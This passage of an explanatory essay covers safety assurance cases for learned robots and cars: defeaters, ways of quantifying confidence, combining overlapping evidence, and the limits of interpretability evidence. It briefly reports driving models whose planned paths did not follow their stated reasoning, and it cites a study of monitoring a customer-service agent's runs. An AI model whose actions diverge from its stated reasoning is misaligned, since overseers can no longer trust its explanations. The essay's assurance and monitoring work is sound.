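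### Challenges an assessor should raise

An assessor can look for defeaters in the claims, in the evidence and in the reasoning between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses the term "undermining" for a defeater that makes the evidence itself unreliable, alongside the rebutting and undercutting kinds. For the arm, the list should include at least these:

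| Defeater | Kind | Result that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses bare forearms in front of cardboard | Rebutting | Independent testers try bare arms, gloves and brown sleeves and cause no misses |
| Stopping suddenly makes the arm drop a box on somebody | Rebutting | The gripper holds the heaviest box in every stop from full speed |
| The labellers marked only torsos | Undermining | Two people relabel a random sample from the written definition, and both mark forearms |
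| A few volunteers made all 3,750 reaches | Undermining | Results by person show that repeated reaches are effectively independent, or the team tests more people |
| The team tried several networks on the test reaches and reported the best | Undermining | Records show that only the final network ever ran on them |
| The tests used an earlier version | Undercutting | Weights, thresholds and program files match those on the arm |
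| The arm might start when c1 is 0.51 | Undercutting | The proof covers every c1 from 0.5 to 1 and every c2 from 0 to 1 |
| Memory carries information around the concepts | Undercutting | Swapping whole recordings, with the concept values fixed, never changes a command |
| The network detects the hand too late | Undercutting | The slowest measured stop is faster than the quickest plausible reach |
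| One fault disables both the scanner and the network | Undercutting | Engineers cut each power and data connection in turn, and the arm stops every time |
| Reaches become more common after a shelf moves | Undercutting | The team recounts them after every change of layout and stays below the limit |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is carrying a load, so stopping is on the list.

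Gohar and colleagues want a record of the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and its severity. The reason matters most when somebody dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer can use it to check that decision. They also warn of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look better examined than it is.

Such padding would distort one simple measure of confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to write the number of resolved defeaters next to the total. If the team resolved every defeater in the table except the one about bare forearms, the score would be 10|11. Adding and resolving 29 trivial defeaters would raise it to 39|40, although the network would still miss bare forearms. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore relate confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their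 number.

### Confidence in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging such arguments. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) examine a case's logic, its probabilities, the challenges to it, and the risks that remain. They want confidence to be "indefeasible", meaning that assessors have considered every credible doubt and are confident that none would change the decision. Some doubts may remain if they are too small to matter.

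The first check is whether the smaller claims entail the larger one. If they only suggest it, either the step is wrong or a claim is missing. The arm's argument would fail this check without the claim about reaches across the pallet, because a working scanner doesn't protect people it can't detect.

Each item of evidence supports two claims. The first reports a measurement, such as "the network detected all 3,750 staged reaches". The second is a claim useful to the safety case, such as "the network misses at most one real reach in 1,250". The writer has to justify the step from the first to the second, in this example by showing that staged reaches resemble real ones.

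Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger with a wartime example. American analysts counted bullet holes in returning planes and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselages and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the engines needed the armour, even though they had fewer holes, because planes with heavy engine damage hadn't come back to be counted. The arm's log could mislead in the same way. If it saves pictures only when c1 rises, it will contain no pictures of people whom the network missed completely, however many there were.

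Assessors next challenge the argument with defeaters. They resolve each one or accept it as a remaining doubt, then judge how likely each accepted doubt is to matter and how bad the worst result would be. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call a doubt significant if its risk alone exceeds the limit for concern, and they don't allow significant doubts to remain. Minor doubts may remain if their combined risk is small enough. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be acceptable, but not 100. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds doubts about the system's surroundings, which developers can't control but can monitor after release.

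The method assigns numerical confidence last, and only to arguments that have passed the logical check. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) find that the method remains limited in how it measures confidence, manages remaining doubts and handles defeaters in practice.

### Combining items of evidence that overlap

Three items of evidence can justify very different levels of confidence, depending on how they relate. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report works through an example with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

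| Relation between the three items | Calculation | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims must hold, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts (10%, 15% and 20%) | At least 55% |
| All three must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All three must hold, and each builds on the one before | Multiply 90% by the conditional confidences, 89% and 95% | 76.1% |
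| Each covers a separate half, 30% and 20% of the concerns | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| All support the same claim but may share every weakness | Take the highest | At least 90% |
| All support the same claim, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The arm's safety case requires its perception, decision and no-bypass claims to all be true. If the assessor's doubts about them are 5%, 1% and 2%, the assessor can be at least 92% confident that all three hold. The remaining doubt, at most 8%, is about the argument and is not an estimate of how often the arm will fail.

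Combining evidence for a single claim needs a different rule. Suppose camera tests give 90% confidence in the perception claim and simulations give 80%. If the sources of doubt were independent, the combined confidence would be 98%. If both rely on labels that mark only torsos, both will miss the same error about forearms, and the assessor should stay at 90%. A probe trained on those labels wouldn't raise that confidence either.

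Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, measured this kind of overlap in 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent. A benchmark's outcome check and a monitor both flagged 161 runs, compared with the 93 expected if the two methods had been independent. Huang attributes the difference to shared labels and counts such sources as a single source of evidence. All the methods together left 49 runs unflagged, and Huang doesn't count these as evidence of good behaviour. The arm's assessor could sort the requirements under Huang's three headings: established, addressed but not established, and unaddressed.

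The claim that two pieces of evidence are independent also needs evidence. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply by their 90% confidence that the two methods are sufficiently different, which gives 89.5%, less than testing gave alone. This seems too low, because the testing result still holds if the methods overlap. Giving the combined 99.5% a weight of 0.9, and testing's 95% the remaining 0.1 for the case where the methods overlap, results in about 99%.

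Poor labels can weaken the evidence from a successful test. Bloomfield and Rushby model a test whose standard for correct answers may be wrong. With their invented figures, an incorrect system passes 33% of the time. This falls to 13% if they first require strong evidence that the specification is testable. For the arm, the labelling definition serves as the specification, so an hour spent checking it may strengthen the argument more than another thousand pictures.

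Researchers disagree about how far to trust such figures. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods of quantifying confidence and got implausible results from all of them by changing details of the original examples. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these problems, but they still treat its results as judgments. They recall that people interpreted the words "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also recall that managers trusted numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals. The arm's assessor should therefore use the numbers mainly to find which doubt matters most.

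### Published arguments for learned cars and robots

Recent safety arguments for complete learned vehicles rely more on hazard analysis, development records and tests of behaviour than on concepts or explanations. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents RAISE, a method for cars that follow their users' instructions. The paper applies it to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that drives with a camera in a simulator and comments on its driving in words.

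Yu and colleagues list five functions in their hazard analysis, including processing the camera image, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They combine these with nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing, and consider what would happen if each function failed. Yu and colleagues also add "safe events", which describe what should happen after a harmless instruction, because a car that rejected every instruction would never reach its destination. They use two GSN templates to turn the results into goals. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as reversing towards a pedestrian, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones.

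Yu and colleagues analyze SimLingo's commentary as another function that could fail. They don't present it as a reason to trust the driving, and they leave templates for explainability to future work. This is sensible because other driving models have planned paths that didn't follow their written reasoning. A test of the rejection goal should also check what the car does, because a car that answers "I can't reverse now" and then reverses has failed.

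The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the simulator. The writer would have to add a tolerated failure rate before any test could refute this. A case for real roads would also need evidence that the results carry over from simulation.

Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, developed their framework for end-to-end driving systems. It divides the argument into requirements, testing and operation after release. Within each phase, the safety case writer considers people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. A concept test could count as a measurement, but the framework doesn't require one.

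In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) derive a tolerated failure rate for a learned classifier from the hazards of the whole robot. They then estimate the chance that the classifier misclassifies a random input, using how often different inputs occur and how robust it is to small changes in them. Their case studies include underwater and ground robots. The method treats the classifier as a black box, so it works equally well with or without a concept layer.

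In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include "mechanistic" evidence among seven families of evidence for AI systems in general. They also observe that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks can't be interpreted in causal terms. The writer of a safety case can therefore include mechanistic evidence under this classification, but still has to establish that it is sound.

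Concepts play a larger part in arguments about single components. Costa de Araujo and colleagues used concept results for their traffic sign recogniser, and Schwalbe and Schels made correct concepts one of three goals for a camera-based network. In both, the concepts support the argument that a classifier works, but the rest of the vehicle needs other evidence.

### How much weight interpretability deserves

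The best argument for interpretability starts from how long testing takes. Commercial aircraft may have at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to establish this. Aviation instead relies partly on prior confidence, which comes from engineers' understanding of the design. If they are 95% confident that a system has no critical faults and then observe n hours without a failure, a conservative calculation lets them expect about 10 × n more failure-free hours. Without prior confidence, they would have only an even chance of another n. A learned robot needs a replacement for that understanding, and readable concepts are an obvious candidate.

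Interpretability can also supply a different kind of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second result adds most when it is likely if the claim is true but unlikely given only the first result. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the arm's network responds to people and not to the ceiling lights. Another successful test in the same warehouse might have a probability of 95% if this claim is true and 90% if it is false, so it would raise confidence only to 81%. If engineers darken the lights in the recorded pictures and c1 stays high for people, that result might have a probability of 95% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false, which would raise confidence to almost 99%.

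Where no accident is acceptable, engineers can't wait for failures to happen, so they need the kind of prediction Ward describes. The arithmetic for the arm's decision part provides it, because it covers pictures that nobody has taken.

The opposing argument is that interpretability makes a case more persuasive without proving what matters. Prior confidence works for aircraft software because engineers can reasonably believe that it contains no critical faults. Nobody could be 95% confident that a perception network never misses anyone, especially one that has missed 10 people in 2,000 pictures. The calculation can support the arm's decision part and wiring, but not its detection of people. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a "dependability perspective", which holds that nobody can assure the accuracy of learned perception. Engineers who share this view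 rely on guards and several layers of defence.

Explanations can also increase trust more than they increase accuracy, as they did in Furby and colleagues' study, and a clear status line might have the same effect on an assessor. The ceiling-light experiment also needs less interpretability than it seems to, because engineers could darken the pictures and observe whether the arm stays still.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues had already raised these doubts in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a white paper written for a group that included Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF. They named explainability as one of seven main challenges, but left open how far certification needs it and when an explanation is acceptable. They thought complete causal explanations were very hard to obtain, and noted that a sufficiently complete causal model could replace the neural network.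 For a driver who has to take over quickly, they thought showing which object caused the decision was more useful than showing how the network processed it.

The sceptics are mostly right about the warehouse arm, because a scanner or a panel can protect people without anyone understanding the network. Their advice is harder to follow for a humanoid that falls over when it stops, or for a car, where a guard that has to recognise pedestrians may need learned perception too. Outcome testing is also too slow to show that these machines have very low failure rates. Interpretability could be one of the few ways to find a dangerous fault before it causes an accident, but finding no fault wouldn't show that the failure rate is low enough.

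The two sides should be able to agree that bad results deserve more weight than good ones. If c1 drops when engineers darken the lights, the network has a fault that the team must fix. If c1 stays high, the team has ruled out only one of many possible faults. A proof that covers every possible input fully supports the claim it proves, but it is not evidence that the concepts are accurate.

An assessor can check how much the concept evidence contributes by removing it from the argument and recalculating the risk. If there is a panel behind the pallet, the arm's total risk doesn't change, so the evidence is useful background at most. If there is no panel, removing the evidence leaves the argument with nothing that limits what the arm does when somebody reaches across the pallet. The argument would then have to allow for a dangerous failure every 1,000 hours instead of every million, so the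 assessor should examine the concept evidence as strictly as the scanner's certificate.
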